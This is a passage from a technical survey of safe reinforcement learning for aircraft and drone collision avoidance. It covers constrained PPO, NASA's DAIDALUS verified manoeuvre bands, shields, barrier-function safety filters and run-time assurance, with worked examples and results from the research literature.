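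The method needs only a modest change to PPO. An additional network estimates the expected cost from each state, and the algorithm judges each action by its combined advantage, A_R − λA_C. Another exercise in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* has a reward advantage of 3, a cost advantage of 0.8 and a multiplier λ of 2. The combined advantage is 3 − 1.6 = 1.4, so the agent becomes more likely to take the action even though it raises the cost. If the multiplier grew to 5, the combined advantage would be −1 and the agent would become less likely to take it.

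*Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* (2026) applies this version of PPO to a drone that flies among obstacles. Its cost includes collisions and a penalty that grows steadily as the drone gets closer to an obstacle than a chosen safe distance. With a safe distance of 2 metres, for example, a clearance of 1.5 metres adds 0.25 to the cost. The cost therefore signals danger before the drone hits anything. However, the limit then applies to a mixture of collisions and close passes, so it is no longer the collision probability that the designer has accepted.

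### What a limit on the average permits

A limit of one collision in a thousand encounters restricts only the average collision rate, so the collisions can be concentrated in a few encounters. Suppose 99% of encounters are easy and the agent collides in 0.01% of them, while 1% are hard and it collides in 9% of those. The average is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.09, or just under 0.001, so this policy satisfies the limit even though it is unsafe in hard encounters.

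Setting the limit to zero does not solve this problem, because the term J_C − d can then never be negative, so λ rises after every collision and never falls. The agent becomes more and more cautious, and, as explained earlier, an aircraft that manoeuvres for all traffic is unacceptable.

Other researchers apply the limit at a finer scale. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) notes that a limit on total cost can permit violations at particular points along a path, which for a drone may mean a collision. It limits a smoothed version of the worst moment of each flight, so that a long safe stretch cannot make up for one very close pass. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network to give each state its own multiplier, which would allow a higher penalty in the hard encounters.

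Neither kind of limit prevents violations during training. *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that they are inevitable when an agent has to learn by interaction which actions are unsafe. The multiplier λ also reacts late. It keeps rising as long as the collision rate is above the limit, so by the time the agent is safe enough, the penalty may be far too high. The agent then becomes overcautious, λ falls, and the risky behavior returns. The *Augmented Lagrangian* paper describes this cycle and adds a penalty that grows with the square of the current violation. This penalty takes effect immediately, while λ is still adjusting. It makes training steadier, but it applies only after the agent has broken the limit.

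In a simulator these violations hurt nobody. The rarity of collisions is a more serious problem, because it also affects the final policy. To adjust λ, the algorithm needs an estimate of the collision probability. Suppose the limit is one in ten thousand and each estimate comes from a batch of 100 encounters. A policy exactly at the limit will have no collisions in 99% of batches, and a policy ten times as dangerous will have none in 90%. In most batches the estimate is therefore zero for both policies, and the algorithm lowers λ. When a batch does contain a collision, the estimate rises to at least 1%, a hundred times the limit, and λ jumps.

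Larger batches help, but they would have to be very large. The relative standard error of an estimated probability p is about 1/√(np) for n encounters. Estimating a probability of one in ten thousand with a relative standard error of 20% therefore takes 250,000 encounters for each estimate. At 30 seconds an episode, the Cranfield agent's entire training covered about 350 encounters.

Designers can instead train on a set with many more dangerous encounters, as Cone and colleagues also did. About 40% of their training encounters would have led to an NMAC if the ownship had done nothing. They suspect that this made the agents too cautious, which would explain why so many of them alerted all the time. With a constrained method, the designer would also have to weight each encounter by how often it occurs in real traffic, since a limit of one in ten thousand is much stricter on such a set than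 in real traffic.

### Rewards and constraints in later aviation research

Most learned systems for keeping aircraft apart still put safety in the reward. In *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026), drones that adjust their speeds receive −1 for a near mid-air collision (NMAC), and the simulator removes both aircraft. In *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (2025), Li, Liu and colleagues start training in light traffic with mild penalties, then raise both the traffic density and the weight on safety as the agent improves. This training schedule, combined with a policy network that can represent several good manoeuvres at once, reduced NMACs in the densest traffic by about 59% compared with the next-best method. The success rate in that traffic was 94.1%, so about one flight in 17 still failed in some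 way.

Members of the Cranfield team have continued to use reinforcement learning. *Adaptive Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Solver for Tactical Conflict Resolution* (Fremond, Xu and Inalhan, 2025) again uses PPO, this time for a central ground-based system that assigns speeds and flight levels to urban aircraft. The system can deal with any number of intruders, and the researchers evaluate it by existing standards for airborne collision avoidance systems, which addresses one weakness of the 2022 test. However, it provides tactical separation, so another layer would still have to prevent the collisions it missed. *Towards Global Explainability of Artificial Intelligence Agent Tactics in Close Air Combat*, by Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues including Inalhan and Tsourdos, is about explaining the decisions of agents trained for air combat.

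*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with MAF-Net for Safe Trajectory Planning* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most relevant aviation experiments on constrained learning. The task is to guide several airliners around moving thunderstorms without letting them get too close to the storms or to each other. All the aircraft fly at the same level, and each agent can change its heading by up to 30 degrees at each step. A Lagrange multiplier enforces a limit on the expected cost of separation and storm violations.

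They also keep penalties in the reward: −10 for losing separation, −8 for entering a storm area, up to −1 for a heading change and up to −0.5 for a longer route. Reaching the exit earns +10, so one loss of separation cancels out one successful arrival, as in the Cranfield reward. The team chose these weights by trial, so they still had to tune the reward even with the constraint.

The aircraft kept a safe separation in over 99% of cases, compared with 82% for the best earlier method, and the system could handle 45 aircraft in a small area. With moderate errors in aircraft positions, 95.5% of flights still succeeded. The results do not show how much the constraint contributed to these large improvements, because the system also contains a network that the researchers trained beforehand to recognise unsafe headings and replace them with safe ones. This network may have prevented many of the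 violations that the multiplier would otherwise have penalised.

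## NASA's DAIDALUS experiment: learning to choose among verified manoeuvres

An agent that learns from penalties or cost limits can still try any manoeuvre, including one that causes a collision. Researchers at NASA and the National Institute of Aerospace instead let an agent choose among manoeuvres calculated by DAIDALUS (Detect and Avoid Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems), whose algorithms NASA had formally verified. They argued that any manoeuvre the agent chose would then be safe, however it had learned to choose. This argument requires no proof about the neural network, but it depends on how the intruder flies and on whether a safe manoeuvre exists.

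### What DAIDALUS calculates

DAIDALUS acts earlier than TCAS or ACAS X. It is meant to keep the ownship well clear of other traffic, by a much larger margin than avoiding an NMAC requires. NASA designed it to show remote pilots which manoeuvres are safe. According to Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle's *Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation and Dynamic Well Clear Volumes in DAIDALUS*, it is the reference implementation in DO-365, the American standard for detect-and-avoid systems on unmanned aircraft.

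The inputs are the position, altitude, ground speed, vertical speed and track (direction of travel over the ground) of the ownship and each intruder. Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues, in *DAIDALUS*, define a loss of well clear as being too close both vertically and horizontally. By default, too close vertically means within 450 feet. Too close horizontally means within 4,000 feet, or on course to pass within 4,000 feet with a "modified tau" of 35 seconds or less. If r is the horizontal distance, c is the rate at which it is shrinking and D is 4,000 feet, then

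modified tau = (r² − D²) / (r × c)

This resembles the tau in TCAS, but it reaches zero at 4,000 feet instead of at a collision.

Suppose the ownship flies north at 200 feet per second (118 knots), and an intruder at the same altitude flies south towards it at the same speed, 20,000 feet away. They will collide in 50 seconds. Modified tau is (20,000² − 4,000²) / (20,000 × 400) = 48 seconds, so they are still well clear. Modified tau falls to 35 seconds about 12 seconds later, when they are 15,062 feet apart.

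DAIDALUS predicts such a loss, called a conflict, by projecting the intruder in a straight line. It then tries other tracks, ground speeds and vertical speeds for the ownship, and later versions also try other altitudes. It groups these manoeuvres into ranges, called bands, according to whether they lead to a conflict within a chosen lookahead time. If the ownship in the example could turn instantly through an angle θ, it would pass 20,000 × sin(θ/2) feet from the intruder. That is 3,987 feet for a 23-degree turn and 4,158 feet for a 24-degree turn, so the smallest safe turn in whole degrees is 24 degrees. At a realistic turn rate of 3 degrees per second, the smallest safe turn is 26 degrees. With several intruders, a manoeuvre is conflict-free only if it avoids all of them.

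### What NASA proved

Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dowek (2010), in *Formal Verification of Air Traffic Conflict Prevention Bands Algorithms*, corrected an earlier, unproved algorithm that computed such ranges wrongly in some special cases. Their proof uses a continuous function of the ownship's track that is below 1 exactly when the track leads to a conflict. The corrected algorithm finds every track at which the function equals 1 and uses these tracks as boundaries. The function cannot cross 1 between neighbouring boundaries, so testing the midpoint shows whether all the tracks between them lead to a conflict or none do. They checked the proof with a theorem prover, a program that verifies each logical step.

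For DAIDALUS, Muñoz and colleagues proved that the algorithm marks a track as a conflict exactly when turning to it would cause a loss of well clear before the lookahead time. The algorithm therefore neither misses a dangerous track nor rejects a safe one, provided that:

- the intruder flies straight at constant speed
- the ownship turns at a constant rate and then flies straight
- the positions and velocities are correct.

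A later version allows for sensor errors and has proved bounds on the probability of a violation. Each range covers changes to only one aspect of the ownship's motion, so a turn and a climb that are each safe alone may not be safe together.

The proof applies to a mathematical model of the algorithm, which programmers then rewrote in Java and C++. NASA compared the programs with the model in 95 difficult encounters of about 180 time steps each, and the results differed in fewer than 0.1% of the steps. This is good evidence that the code is correct, but it doesn't prove it.

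### An agent that picks a type of manoeuvre

A remote pilot may lose radio contact with a low-flying drone or react too slowly, so ICAROUS, NASA's software for autonomous drones, has to turn the ranges into a single manoeuvre without help. It used to apply the same type of manoeuvre, set by the user, in every encounter. In *A Learning-Based Guidance Selection Mechanism for a Formally Verified Sense and Avoid*, Balachandran, Bajaj and colleagues trained an agent to choose the type instead.

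The agent could change track, ground speed, altitude or vertical speed, and DAIDALUS supplied the amount, such as how far to turn. The state was six numbers giving the intruder's position and velocity relative to the ownship in three dimensions. A small neural network, with two hidden layers of 20 units, turned these into a probability for each of the four actions, and the system drew one action at random according to those probabilities.

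Every simulated encounter began with an intruder that would cause a loss of well clear if the ownship did nothing. The agent received its reward at the end:

R = −2,000 × severity − 1,000 × deviation + 1,000 × arrival

Severity measures the worst loss of well clear, deviation is the furthest the ownship strayed from its flight plan, and arrival is 1 if it reached its waypoint and 0 otherwise. The paper gives no unit for deviation, so it is unclear how much deviation offsets a given loss of separation. After each batch of encounters, the training program adjusted the network to make actions with higher rewards more likely, and training stopped once the average reward passed a threshold.

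The researchers illustrated the method with a well-clear zone 20 metres in radius and 5 metres high, far smaller than the default. They used one network for intruders due to come within 15 metres of the ownship and another for wider passes. In the closer encounters, the agent tended to change speed if the intruder was crossing its path or flying the same way, because this kept the ownship on its planned route. It tended to climb or descend if the intruder was approaching roughly head-on. In wider head-on encounters, it tended to turn, since a small turn was enough.

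These preferences make sense, but the study reports no rate of lost separation and no comparison with a fixed default, so it doesn't show how much the learning helped. The preprint *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for UAS Conflict-Avoidance Maneuvers with Flight-Path Recapture* (2026) compares a conventional rule-based method with a network trained to stay well clear and then return to its flight path. The two performed about equally well, but the network also found a type of manoeuvre that the rules did not contain.

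### Why the agent should not be able to choose badly

Balachandran and colleagues reason that because every manoeuvre DAIDALUS offers is conflict-free and the agent can only choose among them, its choice must be conflict-free whatever the network has learned. An untrained network therefore has the same protection while exploring as a trained one has in service. A collision penalty offers no such protection. Engineers also don't have to verify the network itself, which was very difficult for ACAS Xu.

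DAIDALUS acts as a shield here by removing unsafe actions before the agent chooses, but in the experiment it did not remove all of them. In the closer head-on encounters, no change of speed could prevent a loss of well clear, yet changing speed remained one of the agent's four actions. The agent had to learn from the reward to avoid it. If every available action had been safe, severity would always have been zero and the reward would not have needed to penalise it.

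Training cannot close this gap completely, because the network's output formula gives every action a probability above zero. If the trained network gave a speed change, which is useless in a head-on encounter, a probability of 1% in those encounters, the system would choose it in one of every hundred. A stricter shield would set the probability of any unavailable action to zero before the system draws an action. Version 2 of DAIDALUS makes this easy because, according to NASA's documentation, it returns an infinite value when no resolution is available in a given direction.

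### An intruder that turns after the choice

Even with a complete shield, DAIDALUS's prediction can be wrong because the intruder may not fly straight. Suppose the ownship in the earlier example instantly turns 24 degrees to the right. DAIDALUS predicts that it will pass the intruder at a distance of 4,158 feet. One second later, the intruder turns 24 degrees to its left. Both aircraft now move east at 200 × sin 24° = 81 feet per second, so the sideways gap stays at the 81 feet that the ownship gained in the first second. If neither aircraft manoeuvres again, they will pass 81 feet apart about 54 seconds later, which is an NMAC.

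DAIDALUS recalculates every second, so it would detect the new conflict almost immediately, and the ownship would have plenty of time to turn again. A later turn by the intruder is harder to deal with. If the intruder flies straight until ten seconds before the closest approach and then turns 45 degrees to its left, the aircraft will be on course to pass about 2,340 feet apart, with a modified tau of just under 10 seconds. They will already have lost well clear, and the ownship will be unable to prevent it.

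The conventional rule in a head-on encounter is for both pilots to turn right, which would have increased the separation here. The proof does not assume that the intruder follows this rule or also carries avoidance software. A Tech Briefs article on a framework for resolving conflicts distinguishes manoeuvres that are correct when only the ownship manoeuvres from those that remain correct when both aircraft do. A shield for traffic that also takes avoiding action would need the stronger property.

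Some hazards, such as falling debris, never move in a straight line at constant speed. *GURU* (2026) describes an example in which DAIDALUS turned an aircraft to avoid debris, but the aircraft still came within the experimental limits of 2 kilometres horizontally and 500 metres vertically at some moments. A manoeuvre based on a forecast of the debris's movement kept the aircraft outside these limits.

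### When no conflict-free manoeuvre is left

If the ownship's sensors detect the head-on intruder at only 10,000 feet, modified tau is already (10,000² − 4,000²) / (10,000 × 400) = 21 seconds. The aircraft have lost well clear, and every manoeuvre in the ranges DAIDALUS calculates is a conflict. DAIDALUS then looks for recovery manoeuvres, which regain well clear as soon as possible while keeping a smaller minimum distance. A continuous right turn at 3 degrees per second qualifies here because it would keep the aircraft about 3,000 feet apart. The agent can still choose from a verified set, but with a weaker guarantee.

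Version 2 of DAIDALUS shrinks the minimum distance step by step until it either finds a recovery manoeuvre or reaches the size of an NMAC, which is 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In a head-on encounter where the sensors detect the intruder at 3,500 feet, the ownship has 8.75 seconds to manoeuvre. Turning continuously at 3 degrees per second gives a separation of about 400 feet. If the ownship can climb or descend at no more than 500 feet per minute, it gains at most 73 feet of vertical separation. Changing speed doesn't help. No single manoeuvre achieves either minimum, so DAIDALUS offers no recovery manoeuvre for the agent to choose.

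In the most dangerous encounters, the safe set is empty, but the aircraft must still choose a manoeuvre. Turning is much better than flying straight on, because it may lead to a pass at 400 feet, which is an NMAC but not a collision. The proof can't be used to choose between them because it treats all violations alike, so designers need a separate rule for these encounters.

### Whether a sequence of safe choices is safe

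The proof about tracks applies to a turn that the ownship completes, but an agent that chooses again every second may abandon a turn partway through. In the original encounter, with the intruder 20,000 feet away, both a right turn and a left turn are safe at first. Suppose the agent alternates between right and left every second, and the ownship turns at 3 degrees per second. The ownship's heading then stays within 3 degrees of north. After about five seconds, neither turn can preserve well clear. Well clear is lost after 12 seconds, even though each turn the agent chose in the first few seconds would have been conflict-free if completed.

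Balachandran and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem. They warn that optimising the selection may introduce "non-convergence", and that designers must understand the effects before using such a method in safety-critical systems. They could not learn much about repeated choices from their training, because it credited the reward for each encounter to a single action. Version 2 of DAIDALUS has optional logic to make its guidance more persistent, which should reduce such switching.

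*Safety verification of conflict resolution manoeuvres* (Tomlin, Mitchell and Ghosh, 2001) models a manoeuvre as a sequence of segments, each with a constant heading, bank angle or airspeed, and analyses the sequence as one system. An agent that can choose again at every step is safe only if every permitted choice leads to a state in which at least one permitted choice remains. The DAIDALUS proof does not establish this, even for an intruder that flies straight.

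### Reachable sets and a shield for urban air traffic

*Safe and Scalable Real-Time Trajectory Planning Framework for Urban Air Mobility*, by Taye, Valenti and colleagues at George Washington University and the software company MathWorks, describes a planner that does not assume intruders fly straight. It is designed for small aircraft that carry passengers and cargo around a city. Each aircraft plans its own path without communicating with the others and tries to avoid every intruder's reachable set, the region the intruder could reach in the next few seconds by any available manoeuvre.

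The planner estimates this region by simulating random manoeuvres and fitting a bound on how quickly their paths spread apart. If two paths start a distance d₀ apart, the bound after t seconds has the form

d₀ × K × e^(gt)

where the program learns K and g from the simulations. With K = 1.2 and g = 0.3, for example, paths that start 10 metres apart can be at most 54 metres apart after five seconds. The bound is correct only with high probability, because it comes from a limited number of simulations.

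The planner treats the choice of manoeuvre as an MDP but does not learn a policy by trial and error. At each step, it considers 2,250 combinations of 15 climb or descent angles, 15 bank angles and 10 speeds. Each resulting state earns up to 200 points for being close to the destination. A state inside an intruder's reachable set loses points, with a penalty that is at least 500 at the centre of the set and shrinks with distance from it. The basic version picks the action with the highest score. Because safety is only a penalty in this score, the aircraft can still enter a reachable set when the airspace is crowded.

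The shielded version removes every action that leads to a negative score, but this could still leave some actions that enter a reachable set. The penalty shrinks by 3% per unit of distance from the centre, so a penalty of 500 falls to 148 after 40 units. Near the destination, a state that far from the centre could have a positive score while still inside the set.

If the shield removes every action, the aircraft is in deadlock. The planner then switches to emergency manoeuvres with climb, descent and bank angles of 30 to 70 degrees, compared with a normal maximum of about 20. Taye and colleagues also tried a version without a shield, which used an extra reward to encourage the aircraft to move to higher-scoring states.

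They tested all three versions in a deliberately difficult scenario where every aircraft had to cross the centre of an area 15 kilometres in radius. The table gives the average number of NMACs over 25 runs.

| Aircraft | Basic planner | With shield | With extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.36 | 1.40 | 0.24 |
| 32 | 9.96 | 2.61 | 1.48 |

With 32 aircraft, the shield reduced NMACs by 74%, although the paper's abstract gives 78.71%. With 16, it made no difference. The extra reward did better than the shield in both cases, but the results varied so much between runs that the difference with 32 aircraft could be due to chance. With 32 aircraft and the shield, each decision took 0.23 seconds on average, which is fast enough to use in flight.

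Taye and colleagues also present a theorem that an aircraft can always choose an action that avoids the reachable sets and makes progress towards its destination, provided it knows the terrain and every nearby aircraft's position and capabilities. They reason that an aircraft can avoid the reachable sets if it knows where they are, but this assumes that an action that avoids them exists, and in a deadlock none does. The planner averaged 0.13 deadlocks with 32 aircraft, in simulations with perfect sensing and identical aircraft, as the theorem assumes. If that average is per run, deadlocks can explain only a small share of the 2.61 NMACs. The rest must then have happened while the shield still allowed at least one action, so some of the actions it allowed were unsafe.

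## Overriding unsafe actions while an agent learns

The agent in NASA's DAIDALUS experiment chose from a short list of manoeuvres, so a shield could remove unsafe ones before the agent chose. Many agents instead choose from a continuous range, such as any turn rate up to 3 degrees per second. A safety filter, which aviation engineers call run-time assurance, suits these agents better because it only has to check the chosen action and, if necessary, replace it.

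Deciding which actions are safe is the hard part. A filter's test must always leave at least one safe action for the next step, and the DAIDALUS proof does not guarantee that one will remain.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, h, can provide this test. It assigns a number to each state, which is zero or positive where the aircraft is safe and negative elsewhere. The states where h is at least zero form the safe set. The filter permits an action only if

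dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under that action, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. h is allowed to fall quickly far from the edge of the safe set, only slowly near the edge, and not at all at the edge, so an aircraft that starts in the safe set stays in it.

Suppose a drone that can change its velocity instantly must stay 50 metres from a mast. Let h be the distance minus 50, and let α(h) be 0.2h. At 150 metres, h is 100 and the drone may approach at up to 20 metres per second. At 60 metres the limit is 2 metres per second, and at 50 metres the drone may not approach at all.

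If the agent proposes an action û, the filter finds the nearest safe action u by solving

minimise ‖u − û‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where u must be an action that the aircraft can perform. If the agent proposes 30 metres per second towards the mast and 10 sideways from a distance of 150 metres, the filter reduces the approach speed to 20 and leaves the sideways speed at 10.

### Why distance alone is not enough

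An aeroplane cannot stop or change direction instantly. *Composition of Safety Constraints For Fixed-Wing Collision Avoidance Amidst Limited Communications* (2019) shows that the distance between two aeroplanes is not a valid basis for h, because by the time they are close it may be too late for them to turn away.

In the earlier head-on encounter, both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, the ownship can turn at 3 degrees per second, and the intruder holds its course. If h is the distance minus 500 feet and α is the same as before, the filter does nothing until the aircraft are 2,500 feet apart. At that point h is 2,000 feet, and the permitted closing speed has dropped to 400 feet per second, which is their actual closing speed. The closing speed must then start to fall, but one second of turning reduces it by only about 0.3 feet per second. No available action satisfies the condition, and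 even with the hardest turn the aircraft pass about 200 feet apart.

A valid h has to account for future motion. One way to build it is to predict the smallest separation that would follow if the ownship started a fixed evasive manoeuvre now, then subtract 500 feet. The table compares the two functions, with a continuous right turn as the manoeuvre.

| Distance now (feet) | h from distance alone | Closest pass if the ownship turns now (feet) | h from the closest pass |
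|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 800 | 300 |
| 3,930 | 3,430 | 500 | 0 |
| 3,500 | 3,000 | 400 | −100 |
| 2,500 | 2,000 | 200 | −300 |

Between 3,930 and 500 feet, the aircraft are not yet too close, but the ownship can no longer prevent an NMAC by turning. The second function correctly classes these states as unsafe and ensures that a safe action exists in every other state, where h is at least zero. In those states, the ownship can start the evasive turn, and the predicted closest pass will not shrink while it keeps turning. The agent may take any other action, provided that the turn could still prevent an NMAC afterwards.

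### An override for a simulated aeroplane

*Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (Squires, Odom and Kira, 2025) tested an override of this kind on a simulated fixed-wing drone weighing about 7 kilograms. The drone had to fly past five waypoints while keeping its speed between 15 and 20 metres per second, its pitch within limits and its altitude above 400 metres. The simulation included no other aircraft, so it did not test collision avoidance itself.

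The agent chose the thrust, bank angle and load factor (lift divided by weight) ten times a second. Because it acted in steps, the researchers used a version of the barrier condition that compares h before and after each step:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − λ) h(present state)

With λ = 0.5, the value they used, the safety margin can at most halve in each step.

Their h is the smallest of five margins: two for speed, two for pitch and one for altitude. The altitude margin allows for a dive by subtracting the height the drone needs to pull out of it. With their figures, a drone diving at 10 degrees and 18 metres per second needs about 0.2 seconds and a metre of height to level off. The evasive turn in the head-on encounter takes nearly ten seconds, so the drone's problem is much easier than avoiding an intruder.

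When an action has a linear effect on the barrier condition, a computer can find the nearest safe action quickly. The bank angle of an aeroplane has a more complicated effect, and finding the exact answer can take too long. Squires and colleagues therefore compared three approximations, all of which were active throughout training:

- The fixed override levels the wings, raises the nose and sets the thrust to hold the current speed. The researchers proved that this action satisfies the condition everywhere in the safe set.
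- The line override searches between the agent's action and the fixed override for the safe action closest to the agent's.
- The network override uses a neural network to suggest a nearby safe action. Because the suggestion may itself be unsafe, the program checks it and falls back on the line override if necessary.

The network override had no unsafe episodes during training, while each of the five reinforcement learning methods it was compared with had at least 10,000. One of the five, TRPO, ignored safety. Two limited the expected safety cost, as in a constrained MDP. The fourth gave each state its own multiplier, and the fifth corrected actions using a learned estimate of their cost.

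However, Squires and colleagues derived the barrier function from the equations of the simulated aircraft, whereas the other methods had to learn from experience what was dangerous. The proof predicts zero violations when the model is right, so observing none does not show how the override would perform on an aircraft that behaved differently from the model.

The override earned slightly less reward than TRPO but more than any of the other methods that took safety into account. Two of those methods nearly eliminated violations, but only near the end of training, and neither learned the task. The small gap with TRPO probably comes from waypoints that the researchers deliberately placed out of reach. A drone that pitches up by at most 10 degrees can climb about 17 metres between waypoints, but some waypoints required a climb of up to 25 metres.

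The fixed override did almost as well as the network override, although it made much larger changes to the agent's actions. It intervened least often. The researchers suggest that the agent learned to avoid triggering it because each intervention was so disruptive. Training was 1.7 times as fast as with the network override. People can also predict what a fixed override will do, which is a considerable advantage in a safety system.

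The team also trained agents to drive a simulated car in traffic. Some agents trained with safety costs learned to crash, because a crash ended the episode at a cost of 1 and driving on could incur a higher total. An override prevents this by blocking the actions that would lead to the crash.

### When avoiding one aircraft conflicts with avoiding another

A filter for two aircraft has only one separation to protect. With a third aircraft, a turn away from one intruder may lead towards the other. Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, show this with a simulated air taxi that faces two others, each over a kilometre away. Every pair is inside its own safe set, meaning that the two aircraft could avoid each other if the third were absent. With all three present, they come too close even though all of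 them try to avoid it. Researchers call this situation a leaky corner.

Choi and colleagues calculate h for a pair of aircraft by finding the largest separation that the two can still maintain if both manoeuvre as well as possible, then subtracting the required distance. This takes less than an hour on a graphics processor, because only five variables describe the pair: two for relative position, one for relative heading and two for the speeds. A third aircraft adds four more variables, which would make the calculation 40⁴, or 2.56 million, times as large on a grid with 40 values per variable. At the same speed, a calculation that takes an hour for two aircraft would take almost 300 years for three.

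Their method therefore tries to keep aircraft out of leaky corners, using three layers:

1. A learned policy steers each aircraft towards its waypoints and away from situations with several close neighbours.
2. A prioritisation step picks the neighbour with the lowest h, which is the most urgent one.
3. A safety filter makes the smallest change that keeps the aircraft clear of that neighbour. Both aircraft solve the same optimisation, and each flies its own part of the answer.

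The policy learns to avoid crowding through a penalty based on a "potential conflict range". Beyond this range, two aircraft can stay far enough apart even if one manoeuvres as badly as possible. For air taxis that must stay 2,200 feet apart, the range is 4,600 feet. An aircraft with only one neighbour inside the range can cooperate with it while the others keep away, so the penalty applies only when two or more neighbours are inside the range and approaching.

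The filter is off for the first half of training. The researchers then turn it on and gradually increase the required separation from zero, because a strict filter from the start would hinder exploration and make the policy too cautious. The simulated aircraft can therefore come dangerously close to each other during training, and the filter's main purpose is to protect aircraft in service.

In a test with eight simulated quadrotors, the method had no near-collisions. Near-collisions occurred in 8.8% of the recorded data with an earlier barrier-function filter and in 9.1% with a method that learns its own barrier function. In a flight with three real quadrotors, the aircraft finished in 12.95 seconds, compared with 25.29 seconds under a policy trained without the filter.

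Air taxis are harder to keep apart because they turn slowly and must maintain at least 60 knots. The researchers simulated them on commuter routes around San Francisco, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, three times the usual horizontal distance for an NMAC. The table gives averages over 25 runs, with near-collisions as percentages of the recorded data.

| | Trained without filter | Trained with filter | Trained with filter and conflict penalty |
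|---|---|---|---|
| Eight aircraft merging: travel time (seconds) | 675.6 | 617.9 | 450.5 |
| Eight aircraft merging: near-collisions | 0.055% | 0.042% | 0.021% |
| Sixteen aircraft crossing: travel time (seconds) | 987.4 | 780.5 | 660.8 |
| Sixteen aircraft crossing: near-collisions | 0.058% | 0.129% | 0.056% |

The full method reduced near-collisions by 62% where routes merged. Where routes crossed, it was hardly any safer than training without the filter, though trips were a third shorter. Training with the filter but no conflict penalty more than doubled near-collisions at the crossing. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only pairs of aircraft, and the method so far works only in two dimensions.

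### Whether agents come to depend on the filter

A filter changes the experience an agent learns from. If the filter always turns the aircraft away in time, the agent never has an NMAC and may not learn to turn without help. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to investigate this in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. Some agents balanced a pendulum, and others docked a spacecraft in two or three dimensions, under a speed limit that dropped as the spacecraft approached its target.

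The team had found serious faults in earlier comparisons, such as starting only the safe method's agents from easier positions. Correcting these faults removed almost all the improvement originally credited to safe learning. For their own study, the team trained ten agents with each set-up, using different random seeds, and tested every final policy 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off.

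The table shows how often agents trained with PPO completed the docking task. A filter switched to a backup controller whenever a simulation showed that the agent's action would leave the backup unable to keep the spacecraft safe.

| Task | Penalty when the filter intervened | Success with filter on | Success with filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
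| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Agents sometimes came to depend on the filter, and the random seed determined which ones did. Penalizing interventions made dependence less likely but did not always prevent it. In the pendulum task, PPO agents trained in the same two ways succeeded every time, with or without the filter.

Agents can also depend on the filter even when their success rate barely changes without it. In a two-dimensional docking task, agents trained without a penalty, using a filter with a predefined safe set, docked 85% of the time with the filter on and 83% with it off. But with the filter off, they broke a speed limit in an average of 155 steps out of 230. Agents trained with the penalty broke it in about one step out of 700.

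Training was most consistently effective with no filter, only a penalty for breaking the safety limits. A filter combined with a penalty for interventions came second, and it often did better with PPO. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that a good reward generally matters more than safe exploration. For a collision avoidance agent that learns in a simulator, this is a reason to add the filter after training, or at least to test the agent without it.

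They also found that filters that switch to a backup at the last moment were better for learning than filters that make small corrections. The late switch lets the agent explore more and gives it more varied experience.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a clearer benefit from training with an override. Its agents choose both a control input and how long to wait before the next one. Longer waits reduce communication. Disabling the override and its penalty together shortened a simulated quadrotor's waits from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds, but the penalty may account for much of the difference.

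Dependence on the filter is a risk even if the filter stays on in service, because a filter failure would leave the aircraft with a policy that had never learned to avoid collisions.

### Recording the proposed or the corrected action

When a filter intervenes, the learning algorithm can record either the action the agent proposed or the one the aircraft flew. Suppose the rewards are those of the first example and the agent proposes to fly straight at an intruder. The filter turns the aircraft instead, and the encounter ends safely with a reward of −1. If the algorithm records the proposed action, the agent learns that flying straight at an intruder earns −1, although it would earn −1,000 without the filter.

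If the algorithm records the corrected action, such as a turn that replaced flying straight, the agent learns the true value of turning but nothing about flying straight. Hamilton and colleagues found that this worked very badly with PPO. In two-dimensional docking with the predefined safe set, agents trained this way never succeeded, with the filter on or off. In the pendulum task, they lasted the full 200 steps with the filter but only 65 on average without it. PPO assumes that recorded actions come from the agent's own policy, and corrected actions do not. The researchers think the agents relied too much on the filter's actions near the safety limits and stopped exploring alternatives.

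The experiments also included soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that can learn from actions its current policy would not choose. With SAC, recording corrected actions worked well for the pendulum, even when the filter was off, but the agents did not learn to dock.

Recording the proposed action with a penalty was the better option. If each intervention in the example subtracts 5 points, flying straight earns −6 and turning earns −1, so the agent learns to turn before the filter acts. The fixed override on the simulated aeroplane may have had a similar effect, because its abrupt manoeuvres probably reduced the agent's reward.

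Hamilton and colleagues also describe a method they did not test, in which the algorithm could record both the corrected action with its actual result and the proposed action with a simulated result. The agent would then learn what unsafe actions lead to without the aircraft having to take them.

### Learning when to switch to a backup

Reinforcement learning can also produce the switch itself. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) studied a drone with an ordinary, unverified autopilot and a backup that turned off the rotors and opened a parachute. An agent decided when to use the backup. The drone had to stay inside a box-shaped geofence, and without intervention, random winds blew it out in about a quarter of simulated flights.

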